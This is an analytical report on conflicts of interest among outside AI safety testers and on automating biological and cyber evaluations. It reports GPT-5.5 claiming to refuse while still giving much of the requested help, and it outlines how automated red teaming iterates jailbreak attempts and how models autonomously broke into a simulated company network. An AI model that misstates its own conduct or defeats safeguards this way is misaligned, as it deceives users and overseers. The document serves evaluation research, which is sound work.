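OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for testing GPT-5.5, a common arrangement in AI evaluation. OpenAI, SecureBio and Apollo Research all rule out payment that depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to favor the developer, but testers still stand to gain from future contracts.

Suppose a firm charges Heron's developer $100,000 per release and expects to test six more releases, for $600,000 in total. If a harsh report lowers its chance of keeping the client from 95% to 75%, the report costs the firm $120,000 on average. That is more than the fee for the test, even though the contract doesn't link pay to findings. If the same report also raised the firm's chance of winning a $600,000 government contract by 20 percentage points, the two effects would cancel out.

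Paying testers in free model credits creates a smaller conflict of interest if the credits cover only the test. If testers can spend leftover credits on their own research, the credits are worth more to them, and they have a reason to want to be paid that way again.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends taking payment from the companies being evaluated. Apollo generally asks them to pay a fair market price, as clients do in established industries. It refuses other grants and investments from them, and it bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in that company's evaluation.

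### OpenAI's publication clauses

A developer that can block publication can influence testers without threatening their income. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. One allows an assessor to use its results for research, education or academic publication if the use is not commercial, reveals no confidential information without advance written permission, and has OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI said it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt doesn't limit its reasons for refusing approval or set a deadline for its decision.

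The same excerpt treats the outputs of "non-public models" as confidential, along with anything the assessor created or discovered by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI hasn't released that version to the general public by the proposed publication date. Under this definition, results from the launch version stop being confidential when the model comes out, though they still need approval. The public never gets the helpful-only version, so results from it stay confidential.

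This could make a reassuring result easier to publish than an alarming one. Suppose a tester working under the same terms finds that the launch version of Heron refuses a dangerous request, while the helpful-only version answers it correctly. The tester can publish the refusal after the release if the company approves. Publishing the helpful-only version's answer, or even reporting that it was correct, also requires permission to disclose confidential information.

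The other excerpts, which OpenAI also calls illustrative, differ in how much they restrict testers. A stricter one treats all of the assessor's work as confidential. A more generous one lets researchers publish non-commercial results from a generally available version without approval, and it ends confidentiality after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret. It also allows disclosures that a law or court requires, if the researcher tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

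Developers have good reasons to see a tester's report before publication, because it might reveal a trade secret, an unfixed weakness or a dangerous biological detail. But they can keep these secret without being able to block the whole report. A contract could list the kinds of information the developer may remove, give the developer two weeks to respond, and let the tester publish everything else.

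OpenAI has allowed publication of unflattering results, such as SecureBio's record score for GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, which it could have kept secret under the strictest reading of the clauses. But a veto can affect a report even if the developer never uses it, because the tester may leave out a sentence that the developer seems likely to object to.

### The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio

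SecureBio's AI division tests models from many companies, including OpenAI. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation granted $17.2 million to SecureBio's Detection division, which looks for outbreaks by sequencing genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. The grant was meant to expand the division's monitoring and produce results faster.

The Foundation is separate from the company that makes OpenAI's models, but its endowment is a roughly one-quarter stake in that company, and their boards are almost identical. The discussions that led to the grant began in May 2025 with an employee of the company, who later moved to the Foundation. A damaging report on an OpenAI model could lower the value of the Foundation's assets, and SecureBio may want another grant when this one runs out.

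SecureBio says that its divisions have separate leaders, budgets and deliverables. The grant gives neither the company nor the Foundation any formal control over what SecureBio's staff say about a model. The Foundation asked to review SecureBio's policies to check that they were robust enough. These measures protect the AI division's budget and its right to speak, but they don't keep its staff from knowing about the money. The AI division's leaders knew the Foundation was considering the grant when their staff tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

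The division's report on GPT-5.5 included serious criticism. SecureBio found that the model sometimes said it was refusing and then gave much of the requested help. On one planning task, the model said it was refusing in every run but still earned points for its answers. SecureBio also called the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "a critical biosecurity consideration". Two months later, SecureBio published GPT-5.6 Sol's weak refusal score and noted that the best models refused more than 90% of high-risk requests.

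These reports are good evidence that the prospect of a grant didn't silence SecureBio, but weaker evidence that it had no effect, because outsiders can't compare them with what SecureBio would have written without that prospect. If its assessments gradually became more generous, the change would be harder to notice than an order to delete a paragraph, and even the people involved might miss it.

The grant is also probably a greater source of conflict than the testing fee. The fee for testing GPT-5.5 isn't public, but a test that lasted about a week is unlikely to have cost more than a small fraction of $17.2 million. Koivula and Tlaie recalled that Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company and ignored signs of fraud. The comparison is imperfect, because Andersen sold consulting to the company it audited, while the Foundation's money goes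 to a division that doesn't test models. In both cases, however, the client or an organisation linked to it pays for something other than the assessment.

Apollo's rule would forbid a similar grant from OpenAI itself, though the wording might not cover a legally separate foundation. Apollo gives up less by following the rule because evaluating AI is its main work. If SecureBio had refused the money, its AI division would have looked more independent, but its outbreak monitoring would have had $17.2 million less. SecureBio also receives money from Anthropic employees while it tests Anthropic's models, so refusing OpenAI's grant would not have removed all its conflicts of interest.

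### SecureBio's conflict policy and its critics

SecureBio published its principles for model assessment in mid-2026, after it had tested GPT-5.5. It asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and accepts no funding from others, and it promises to disclose in every public report which arrangement applied. SecureBio chooses the methods and controls the analysis. Developers see a report in advance and may ask it to remove confidential business information. If SecureBio removes anything, it states whether the omission materially affects the conclusions.

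These principles are hard to reconcile with the strictest of OpenAI's contract excerpts. If OpenAI can refuse approval for any reason, SecureBio controls its report only until it asks to publish. The principles and the excerpt could still both be accurate if SecureBio negotiated different terms, or if OpenAI in practice reviews reports only for confidentiality and accuracy. SecureBio could settle the question by publishing the clause from its own contract, if the contract allows.

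The usefulness of disclosure also depends on where it appears. SecureBio's short summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol test links to a full report and thanks OpenAI for the opportunity, but does not mention funding. Many readers will see only the summary, so a sentence about payment would be more useful there than in the full report.

SecureBio's principles build on AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that SecureBio helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, lists the evaluators METR and Transluce among the other organisations behind the standard. AEF-1 therefore comes largely from the organisations it governs, which know the work best but also have an interest in rules they can meet.

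Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticised AEF-1 for several gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It is lenient about family, friends and colleagues, lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Bak-Coleman gave the invented example of an evaluator whose sister works at the company under test and offers him a better-paid job before he has finished.

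The criticism about future access is the hardest to answer, because no rule for testers can oblige a developer to invite them again. The other gaps are easier to close, and SecureBio may already cover some of them, since it has a fuller conflict policy of its own and promises to disclose relevant conflicts besides funding. But an organisation that follows only the minimum standard could call itself independent while one of its employees is waiting for a job offer from the developer.

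### OpenAI's investment in Red Queen Bio

OpenAI invested in Red Queen Bio, a start-up that develops defences against AI-enabled biological threats. Seetharaman (2025) reported in November that OpenAI led a $15 million funding round, and Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised Red Queen Bio, confirmed this in December. The start-up came out of Helix Nano, a drug company that had already worked with OpenAI on tests of biological risk.

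Several OpenAI leaders also had a personal interest. Altman and a board member, Nicole Seligman, had invested in Helix Nano and were due to receive shares in Red Queen Bio as part of the deal. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had an indirect stake worth less than $2,500. OpenAI told Seetharaman that these executives took no part in approving the investment. Its chief compliance officer and board members without a conflict made the decision.

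About a month after news that OpenAI had invested in Red Queen Bio, OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) described an experiment with the company. GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine method for copying DNA, scientists carried them out, and the method became 79 times as efficient. OpenAI planned to use the results in its assessment of biological risk. The paper introduced Red Queen Bio as "a biosecurity start-up" and did not mention the investment.

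The conflict could have made the model look more capable than it is. OpenAI benefits when scientists believe its models speed up research, and a company that sells defences against AI-enabled threats benefits when those models seem powerful. Critics of paid testing usually fear the opposite, that testers will understate what a model can do. Exaggerating a model's ability is the less dangerous mistake in a safety test, but it can still lead to unnecessary restrictions.

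OpenAI presented the experiment as joint work, so readers had less reason to assume that Red Queen Bio was independent. It also described the improved method in enough detail for other laboratories to try it. Still, the recusals protected only the investment decision. OpenAI didn't tell readers of the experiment about the investment, though it could have done so in one sentence.

### Former colleagues and future employers

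People who move between developers and testing organisations bring useful knowledge. A tester who has worked at a developer may know how to get the most out of its models, but may also have friends there, still own shares in the company or hope to return.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes such ties among the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, according to a staff biography quoted in the paper. METR, which measures how well models can complete long tasks on their own, has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also shares a research centre with employees of some developers.

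Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it followed the rules for financial auditors, who generally count as conflicted if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. METR's disclosure gives readers fair warning, but it doesn't show that friendship changed a result. These examples also come from organisations that mostly test general abilities. Weapons specialists from universities or government laboratories may have fewer friends at AI companies, though developers are now recruiting from the same small group.

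Shares and future jobs can be worth far more than a testing fee. *Five Things* cited median pay of nearly $557,000 for engineers at Anthropic, of which 44–57% was equity. Koivula and Tlaie noted that former employees often have to wait before they can sell their shares. A tester who still holds such shares profits if the developer does well, even without any contact with former colleagues.

Recusal works well in a large organisation, but in a small one it removes scarce expertise. If one of the three SecureBio biologists who questioned GPT-5.5 had owned shares in OpenAI and stepped aside, SecureBio would have lost a third of the panel and perhaps its only specialist in some subjects.

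### Working for the regulator and the companies

SecureBio works for developers and also has contracts with the European Commission and CAISI, the American government institute. It may therefore help a regulator assess models it has already assessed for their developers.

This creates a conflict even if no developer applies pressure. If SecureBio discovered a flaw in one of its tests, it would have to admit to the regulator and several companies that they had relied on faulty scores. It would also know about the Commission's private tests while advising the companies that will have to take them, and even a hint about the tests' content would be valuable to those companies.

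Some of SecureBio's rules reduce these risks. It keeps some questions secret and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest, which can reveal whether a developer has trained on the test. When it runs private tests for developers, it withholds the solutions and reports only summary scores, so they can't work out which questions the model got wrong. It also publishes corrections when it finds errors. These rules protect the questions better than they protect SecureBio's judgment of its own tests, which someone else needs to review.

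Government contracts also reduce another conflict of interest by making testers less dependent on developers' money. A rule that forced SecureBio to choose between working for regulators and working for companies could make it more dependent on whichever it chose. If it chose regulators, developers would lose one of the few organisations that can test models for biological risk before release.

### Has a conflict changed a finding?

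No public evidence shows that a specialist changed or withheld a finding about weapons or cyber risk to please a developer. The documented cases show conflicts of interest in the form of payments, investments, friendships and powers of approval, but SecureBio's reports on OpenAI's models suggest that its findings were not altered to please the developer. However, altered or withheld findings would be hard to detect from outside, because confidentiality agreements can cover drafts as well as results and a tester may never write a finding down.

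Evidence from other industries is more worrying. Koivula and Tlaie wrote that research on financial auditing shows a systematic bias towards conclusions that suit management when auditors have such incentives. How far this applies to AI testing probably depends on the test. A computer marks most benchmarks, so a tester who wanted to favour a developer would have to change the questions or the set-up. An expert who rates uplift from 0 to 4 could give a 2 instead of a 3 without breaking any rule or even noticing the bias. Conflicts therefore probably matter most in expert probing, which is also the work that most needs scarce specialists.

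Researchers could measure whether the prospect of future work affects testers' ratings, and they would not need access to an unreleased model. They could give 20 biologists the same 30 answers from an old model and tell ten of the biologists that the answers came from a company that might hire them for its next test. If those ten consistently rated the answers as less dangerous than the other ten did, the prospect of work would be a likely cause. A developer could run a similar check by removing its name from some answers before sending them to its usual testers.

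OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists separate outside evaluations of biological ability by SecureBio and CAISI. Comparing paid and government testers across many models might eventually reveal a pattern in their findings. The comparison would need care because the two groups may use different tests, and CAISI has hired SecureBio to develop biological evaluations.

### Which remedies survive a shortage

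The remedies address different parts of the problem, and a shortage of testers makes some of them much harder to use.

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains | Effect of a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing payment | The fee as a reason for leniency | Need for access, hope of a job | Harder, because some of the few testers can't afford to work unpaid |
| Disclosure | Secrecy about a conflict | The conflict itself | Still easy, but readers may have no unconflicted tester to consult instead |
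| Pooled funding | The developer's control of the fee | The developer's control of access | Little harder, though the same firms may receive most of the money |
| Assignment by a third body | The developer's choice of tester | Testers' existing ties | Harder, because there are few people to assign |
| Waiting periods | Recent and prospective jobs | Friendships and older ties | Hardest, because each ban shrinks the pool |
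| Guaranteed publication rights | The developer's veto | Fear of losing the next contract | No harder, and scarce testers may be able to demand them |

In a small field, a waiting period can leave almost nobody eligible to test. Suppose six chemists are qualified to test an AI model. One works for its developer and another for a rival. Two were paid to test the previous version within the last two years, and one is considering a job offer from the developer. A two-year ban on working for a former client or a prospective employer would rule out the last three, leaving one chemist, whose judgment nobody could check. The ban could also discourage people from testing if they hope to work for a developer later. The same rule would hardly affect the developer if 600 chemists were qualified.

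Koivula and Tlaie proposed that assessors who work with a single AI company should be replaced after a set period, as auditors of listed British companies must be. But if only two firms can do the work, they will take turns, and each will know that the client is likely to come back.

Koivula and Tlaie's main proposal is a common fund. Each leading company would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would choose and pay the assessors, so a developer could not choose a lenient assessor or stop paying a strict one.

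Expert time is cheap for these companies, so money is not the main obstacle. The fund would need developers' cooperation to get its testers access to unreleased models, and developers would still supply most of its money. Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, could provide the first capital, which makes the non-profit's independence especially important. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommended that no evaluator should depend on a single funder and that companies should hold no seats on evaluators' boards. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems, and a developer could gain influence through either.

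When testers are scarce, better contracts are probably the best place to start because they don't disqualify anyone. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights before a review begins, so that a developer can't restrict access after the evaluators find something worrying. It also suggests legal protections and disclosure of financial, professional and personal conflicts. A developer could also promise to use the same tester for its next two releases, regardless of the first report's findings. This would address the tester's fear of losing the next contract, at least until the last of those releases.

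## Replacing expert time with benchmarks, novice trials and automated testing

Conflicts of interest would be easier to manage if each test needed fewer specialists. Developers already save expert time by reusing questions that specialists wrote for earlier models, observing how novices perform instead of asking experts to predict it, and using software to do some of the grading and attacking. These methods save more time on some tasks than on others.

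| Job | What a developer can reuse or hand over | What still needs a specialist at each release |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | The list of steps and bottlenecks | Checking whether the new model changes the list |
| Writing benchmark questions | The whole set, until models outgrow it or train on it | Little, until the set needs replacing |
| Supplying an expert baseline | The scores, as long as the questions stay the same | Little |
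| Expert probing | Earlier prompts and scenarios | Nearly all of it |
| Grading uplift studies | The marking scheme, and perhaps a first round of marking | Checking a sample and settling disputes |
| Red teaming safeguards | Earlier attacks, which software can repeat and vary | Inventing new kinds of attack and, in biology, judging the answers |
| Reviewing methods | Checklists and reporting standards | Deciding whether the evidence supports the conclusion |

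### How virologists built a reusable test

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025, took a lot of expert work that developers don't have to repeat. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped develop the test's 322 questions. Many came from practical problems the contributors had met in their own experiments, and many include images. The writers tried to make the answers hard to find with a web search, and other virologists reviewed the questions.

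SecureBio then tested virologists on questions from their own specialties that they had neither written nor reviewed. This made the comparison with AI models fairer to the humans, since nobody lost marks for not knowing a distant branch of the field. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. Each question listed between four and ten statements, and an answer counted only if it picked out every true statement and no false ones. With five statements, a random guess would succeed about one time in 32, so the virologists' average of 22.1% was well above chance.

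OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test. On the questions in each expert's own specialty, it did better than 94% of them, or all but about two of the 36 virologists in the baseline. AI Frontiers reported that an older model, GPT-4o, first released in May 2024, beat 53% of the experts. Models can therefore overtake a test's baseline while specialists are still writing the test, and in this case the typical virologist may have been behind a public model for most of a year before anyone had a test that could show it.

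Developers helped to pay for the test. Their association, the Frontier Model Forum, supported it through its work with the AI Safety Fund, according to *Latest from the FMF*. The Forum also supported a set of about 1,000 bacterial-threat prompts by Nemesys Insights, Amazon's contractor.

### What a high score stops showing

A test loses its usefulness in two stages. The first begins when models outscore the best human experts, because their scores then have no human equivalent. Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier, scores 60% on a test where the best virologist scored 45%, and its successor scores 75%. The company can tell that the successor is better, but it can't tell what a person who scored 75% could do, because no person has scored that high.

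In the second stage, models reach the test's ceiling and the test can no longer rank them. The ceiling may be below 100%, because some answer keys are wrong. If 5% of the keys are faulty, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 95%, and a higher score might mean only that it gave the same wrong answers as the question writers. Epoch AI noted that the virology questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on.

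People sometimes confuse passing the expert baseline on a test with saturating the test. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 called the virology test saturated because the model had passed the expert baseline. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time, o3's 43.8%, left plenty of room for improvement.

That score is now out of date, because several generations of stronger models have followed. Newer results aren't always comparable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, reports testing its model on only the 107 of the virology test's 279 questions that don't need images. The resulting score can't be compared with o3's or the virologists' unless theirs are recalculated on the same 107 questions. On OpenAI's separate 60-question test of tacit knowledge, Astra scored 90% with refusals counted as successes, which leaves only six questions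 on which a better model could improve.

High scores also affect where developers set their warning levels. AI Frontiers objected that some levels were becoming so high that a virologist skilled enough to cause serious harm would fall below them. Such a virologist would score lower than today's models.

AI models have also reached the maximum score on cyber tests. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and vulnerability research, and 52% on the third group, evading detection. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, so OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on the new version.

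A rebuilt test can therefore be informative again, at least for a while. Rebuilding is easier in cyber because researchers constantly find new flaws in real software, which testers can turn into questions. Biology has no comparable public supply of new problems with known answers. Unpublished laboratory results can serve the same purpose, but someone has to run the experiments and keep the results away from the models.

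### Epoch AI's criticisms of biological testing

Epoch AI's June 2025 figures for the share of each developer's biological tests that were benchmarks are based on very few tests. It counted four benchmarks among ten tests for Claude Opus 4, two among four for o3 and o4-mini, and four among five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One more expert-graded test would have lowered OpenAI's share from 50% to 40%. Epoch AI knew of no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run biological tests.

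Epoch AI considered the virology test much more informative than the other two common benchmarks, LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Some LAB-Bench questions require a model to find a mistake that the writers planted in a public protocol, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy mostly resembles a science quiz.

A high score on even the best biology benchmark is harder to interpret than a low one, as with the unclassified proxies for nuclear work. A model that answers every question may still be of little use to someone who lacks manual skill or a laboratory, and Epoch AI pointed out that the developers' tests hardly covered either obstacle. It concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but did not rule it out, so Anthropic had been largely justified in adopting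 stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

Tests that relied more on people were often harder for outsiders to interpret. In one Anthropic trial, participants without the model scored 25%, and the company would have considered a fivefold improvement a significant additional risk. Epoch AI could not tell whether that meant a score of 125%, because Anthropic had not published the scale. A benchmark might test less deeply than a poorly documented expert exercise, but readers would at least know what the score measured.

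### Novices in a real laboratory

Novice trials test whether people without training can use a model's advice. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest such laboratory trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks, which included growing cells and assembling DNA, together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half the participants could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

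Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. A larger share of the group with models succeeded in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. That group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps in the procedures. After pooling the tasks, Active Site estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but not against a moderate one. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

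In a companion survey, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. The planners had also expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it without a model. OpenAI asks for the same kind of prediction when it has a panel rate how much a model would help a novice. Watching novices is probably a better way to answer that question than asking experts, and it takes less of the experts' time.

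The trial still needed specialists. They advised on the design and on whether publication would be safe. On the second day, the organisers eased the rule for moving on from the first task because so few people had passed it. Later, before they knew which group each result came from, they lowered the standard for success in producing the virus because the original standard didn't suit the materials they had supplied. Only someone who knew the laboratory work could have judged whether these changes were reasonable. Grading took much less expertise, since instruments counted the cells and measured the DNA.

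The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, funded the trial. The Forum had promised that an independent advisory board would review the results before publication, but that board, which authorised publication, included a representative of each funder. The Forum also had a conflict of interest, because its members include the companies whose models the novices used, and those companies would welcome the main result. However, Active Site registered its main measure before the trial began, the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from, and the funders had no authority over the design.

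A trial this large can't be run before every model release. With full attendance, it would have taken nearly 24,000 hours of novices' time. The results came out in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and newer models had appeared by then. Epoch AI had suggested running laboratory trials at regular intervals, such as every six months, and using other tests in between.

### Novices at a computer

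Trials on a computer are cheaper, and their results have been more alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a trial run by staff of SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI. The 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. With models, their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The widely quoted result that models made them about four times as accurate is a ratio of odds.

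On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts without models scored 22.2%. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds took the written tests, including this one, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had an expert baseline.

The models alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices using models. The novices sometimes rejected good advice because they couldn't recognise it. A benchmark that tests a model alone can therefore overstate how much it would help a novice, and a trial with novices can understate what a more skilful user could do with it. A developer needs both kinds of test to estimate the range of help a model could give.

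Neither trial asked novices to plan an attack, and planning is harder to grade. Amazon and Nemesys Insights did ask for attack plans, in a study of an unreleased model across all four CBRN fields. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers invited more than 7,000 people to find 527 suitable non-experts. Some planned with the model, some without it, and some started without it and then used it. The last group let the researchers measure how much the model improved an existing plan.

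Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. Two technical experts and two specialists in areas such as terrorism or law enforcement read each plan. If their scores were too far apart, one or two more experts read it too. The model produced a meaningful improvement only in the radiological field, a result Amazon had also reported for Nova 2.0 Lite. Amazon then strengthened the safeguards, and a repeat test showed no improvement above the threshold.

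Non-experts did the planning in the study, but experts had to grade the plans. The group sizes imply about 700 plans and at least 2,800 expert reviews. Assuming an hour per review, the grading would have taken more than 100 times the 22 hours that SecureBio's biologists spent questioning GPT-5.5. Nemesys had few people to share this work, with 12 technical experts each for chemistry and biology and 11 each for radiological and nuclear plans. Advanced PhD students could qualify as experts. The radiological and nuclear groups were largely the same people, so a blind spot shared by the radiological graders would probably have affected the nuclear results too.

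### Software that marks the answers

Gupta and colleagues named the cost of expert grading as a limit on larger studies and suggested that AI could give the first scores, which experts would then validate. A language model receives the question, the answer and a marking scheme, and returns a score. Specialists have to write the marking scheme only once. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the use of this method in OpenAI's biology tests. Scientists submitted more than 100 protocols for the troubleshooting set, and checks between experts reduced them to 52. Another set has 70 questions on knowledge that only a few experts have. Those experts don't have to return for each new model if the marking scheme captures what they would look for.

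Such graders agree with people more on some tasks than on others. On the reasoning puzzles in *Watson & Holmes* (2026), the best automated grader gave the same mark as a human 87.4% of the time, almost as often as two humans agreed (88.6%). *ResearchRubrics* (2025) had graders decide whether long research reports met each of many criteria. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement with humans was 0.72 to 0.76, at least 12 percentage points below the best agreement between humans. It fell to between 0.53 and 0.57 when graders could also give partial credit. Neither benchmark concerns weapons, and expert plans are more like research reports than puzzles.

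A grader's rate of agreement with experts can be misleading when dangerous answers are rare. If experts consider 50 of 1,000 answers dangerous, a grader that calls every answer harmless agrees with them 95% of the time but catches none of the dangerous ones. *ResearchRubrics* used macro F1, a measure that gives each category equal weight. This grader would score only about 0.49 on it.

An automated grader can also measure the wrong thing for a safety test. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents analyze biological data, uses one because a thorough expert review of every run would be impractical. The grader is instructed to prioritize evidence that the agent finished the analysis over the accuracy of the numbers. That may be sensible for measuring whether agents can complete such work, but a safety tester would want to know whether the result was right.

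Developers therefore need experts to check the automated grader on a sample of answers. In *LabCompiler* (2026), a study of how well software can interpret and repair laboratory protocols, eight biology experts checked 30% of the responses. Two experts scored each of these without knowing which model had written it or the automated grader's result. Under McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, developers should state whether they made such a check, how many experts took part and what qualifications the experts had. For full credit, developers must also report how closely the grader and the experts agreed.

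A developer can use the formula for small panels to work out how many of the automated grader's answers experts need to check. If experts reread 60 randomly chosen answers that the grader called harmless and find no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the share of mistakes among such answers is about 5%. If they reread 299 and find no mistakes, the bound is 1%. These numbers are nearly the same whether the grader marked 3,000 answers or 300,000, so the grader saves more expert time on larger tests. But a new model may write in a way that the grader misjudges, and the experts would then have to check another sample.

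### Software that attacks the safeguards

Automated red teaming uses one model to attack another. The attacking model writes a request meant to get past the target's safeguards, the target answers, and a grader checks whether the answer breaks the rules. The attacking model uses the result to improve its next attempt. It can repeat this many thousands of times and combine tricks human testers have already found.

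OpenAI used intensive automated red teaming to find universal jailbreaks and then strengthened its safeguards against them. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure they no longer work.

A good score against old attacks is weaker evidence about new ones, because the developer has had a chance to fix the weaknesses it already knew about. An automated attacker is also limited by the accuracy of its grader. If the grader misses a short but correct hint about a dangerous procedure, the attacker will treat a success as a failure and move on. In biology, a specialist has to define success before the search begins and read a sample of the results afterwards.

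### The UK's hardest simulated network

Cyber testing has gone furthest in replacing human work during the test itself. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy without human help. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network built for practice attacks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted way in.

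*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. No human attacker had to supply ideas, and another GPT-6.2 Astra run would cost less than two hours of an expert's time at the $100 an hour that OpenAI once paid its testers.

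The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, but building the range took five months of design, construction and security work with the firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. An easy network would have shown little about a model's ability to attack a well-run company, so the builders needed to know how such companies defend themselves. They also needed to look for weaknesses they had left by accident.

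Specialists also had to interpret the result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons for caution: the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Software can record that a model reached its target, but someone who understands networks has to decide how much the error helped and whether real defenders would have noticed the attack. The institute's specialists also recognised that the models had formed hypotheses, run experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the specialists had not seen in earlier ranges.

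The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer". Five months of specialist work produced one very informative result, but the range is already too easy for the best models. Both models succeeded in every completed run, so the range can now distinguish them only by time and cost. The institute can still use it to check whether a less capable model has caught up, but will need a harder network or active defenders to measure progress beyond GPT-6.2 Astra.

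### Do capable models end the shortage or worsen it?

If a model can outscore nearly every virologist, perhaps it can also do the virologist's part of the testing, such as writing questions, grading plans and explaining why an experiment would fail. It could do this at any hour and for many developers at once. The evidence is strongest where a specialist has already defined a good answer. Automated graders can apply a marking scheme, and automated attackers can repeat and vary known attacks. A developer could reasonably expect to need far fewer expert hours for this work than in 2024.

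The opposing claim is that as models improve, fewer people can check them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* warns of "a point where even human experts can no longer reliably evaluate LLM performance". An ordinary virologist can correct a student's protocol but may not be able to tell whether a stronger model's unfamiliar design is brilliant or wrong. A second model could check the design, but it might make the same mistakes as the first.

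Both claims can be true, because the hours of expert work and the number of people qualified to do it can fall together. As an invented example, suppose that testing Heron once took 500 expert hours and 300 people were qualified to help, so each needed to give less than two hours. Reused questions and automated grading then cut the work to 190 hours, but Heron has become so capable that only 20 people can judge what remains. Each of them now has to give nine and a half hours, so the shortage is worse even though total demand has fallen by 62%.

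Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether testers can check an answer without being as skilled as the model that gave it. In cyber they often can, because running an attack shows whether it works. Specialists still have to build realistic targets, but they don't have to find the attack themselves. In ordinary biology, a laboratory can test a procedure that no expert is sure about. This is slower than running a cyberattack, but the experiment doesn't become less reliable as models improve.

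Nobody can safely or legally settle a question about a complete weapon by experiment. Gupta and colleagues acknowledged that their graders' estimates of success were projections, because no one may carry out the plans. Automation can free specialists from routine marking, but it can't test whether the plans would work. The people it frees, such as doctoral students who would otherwise grade chemistry plans, may also not be the ones a developer needs.

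## Rules that require outside testers, and efforts to train more of them

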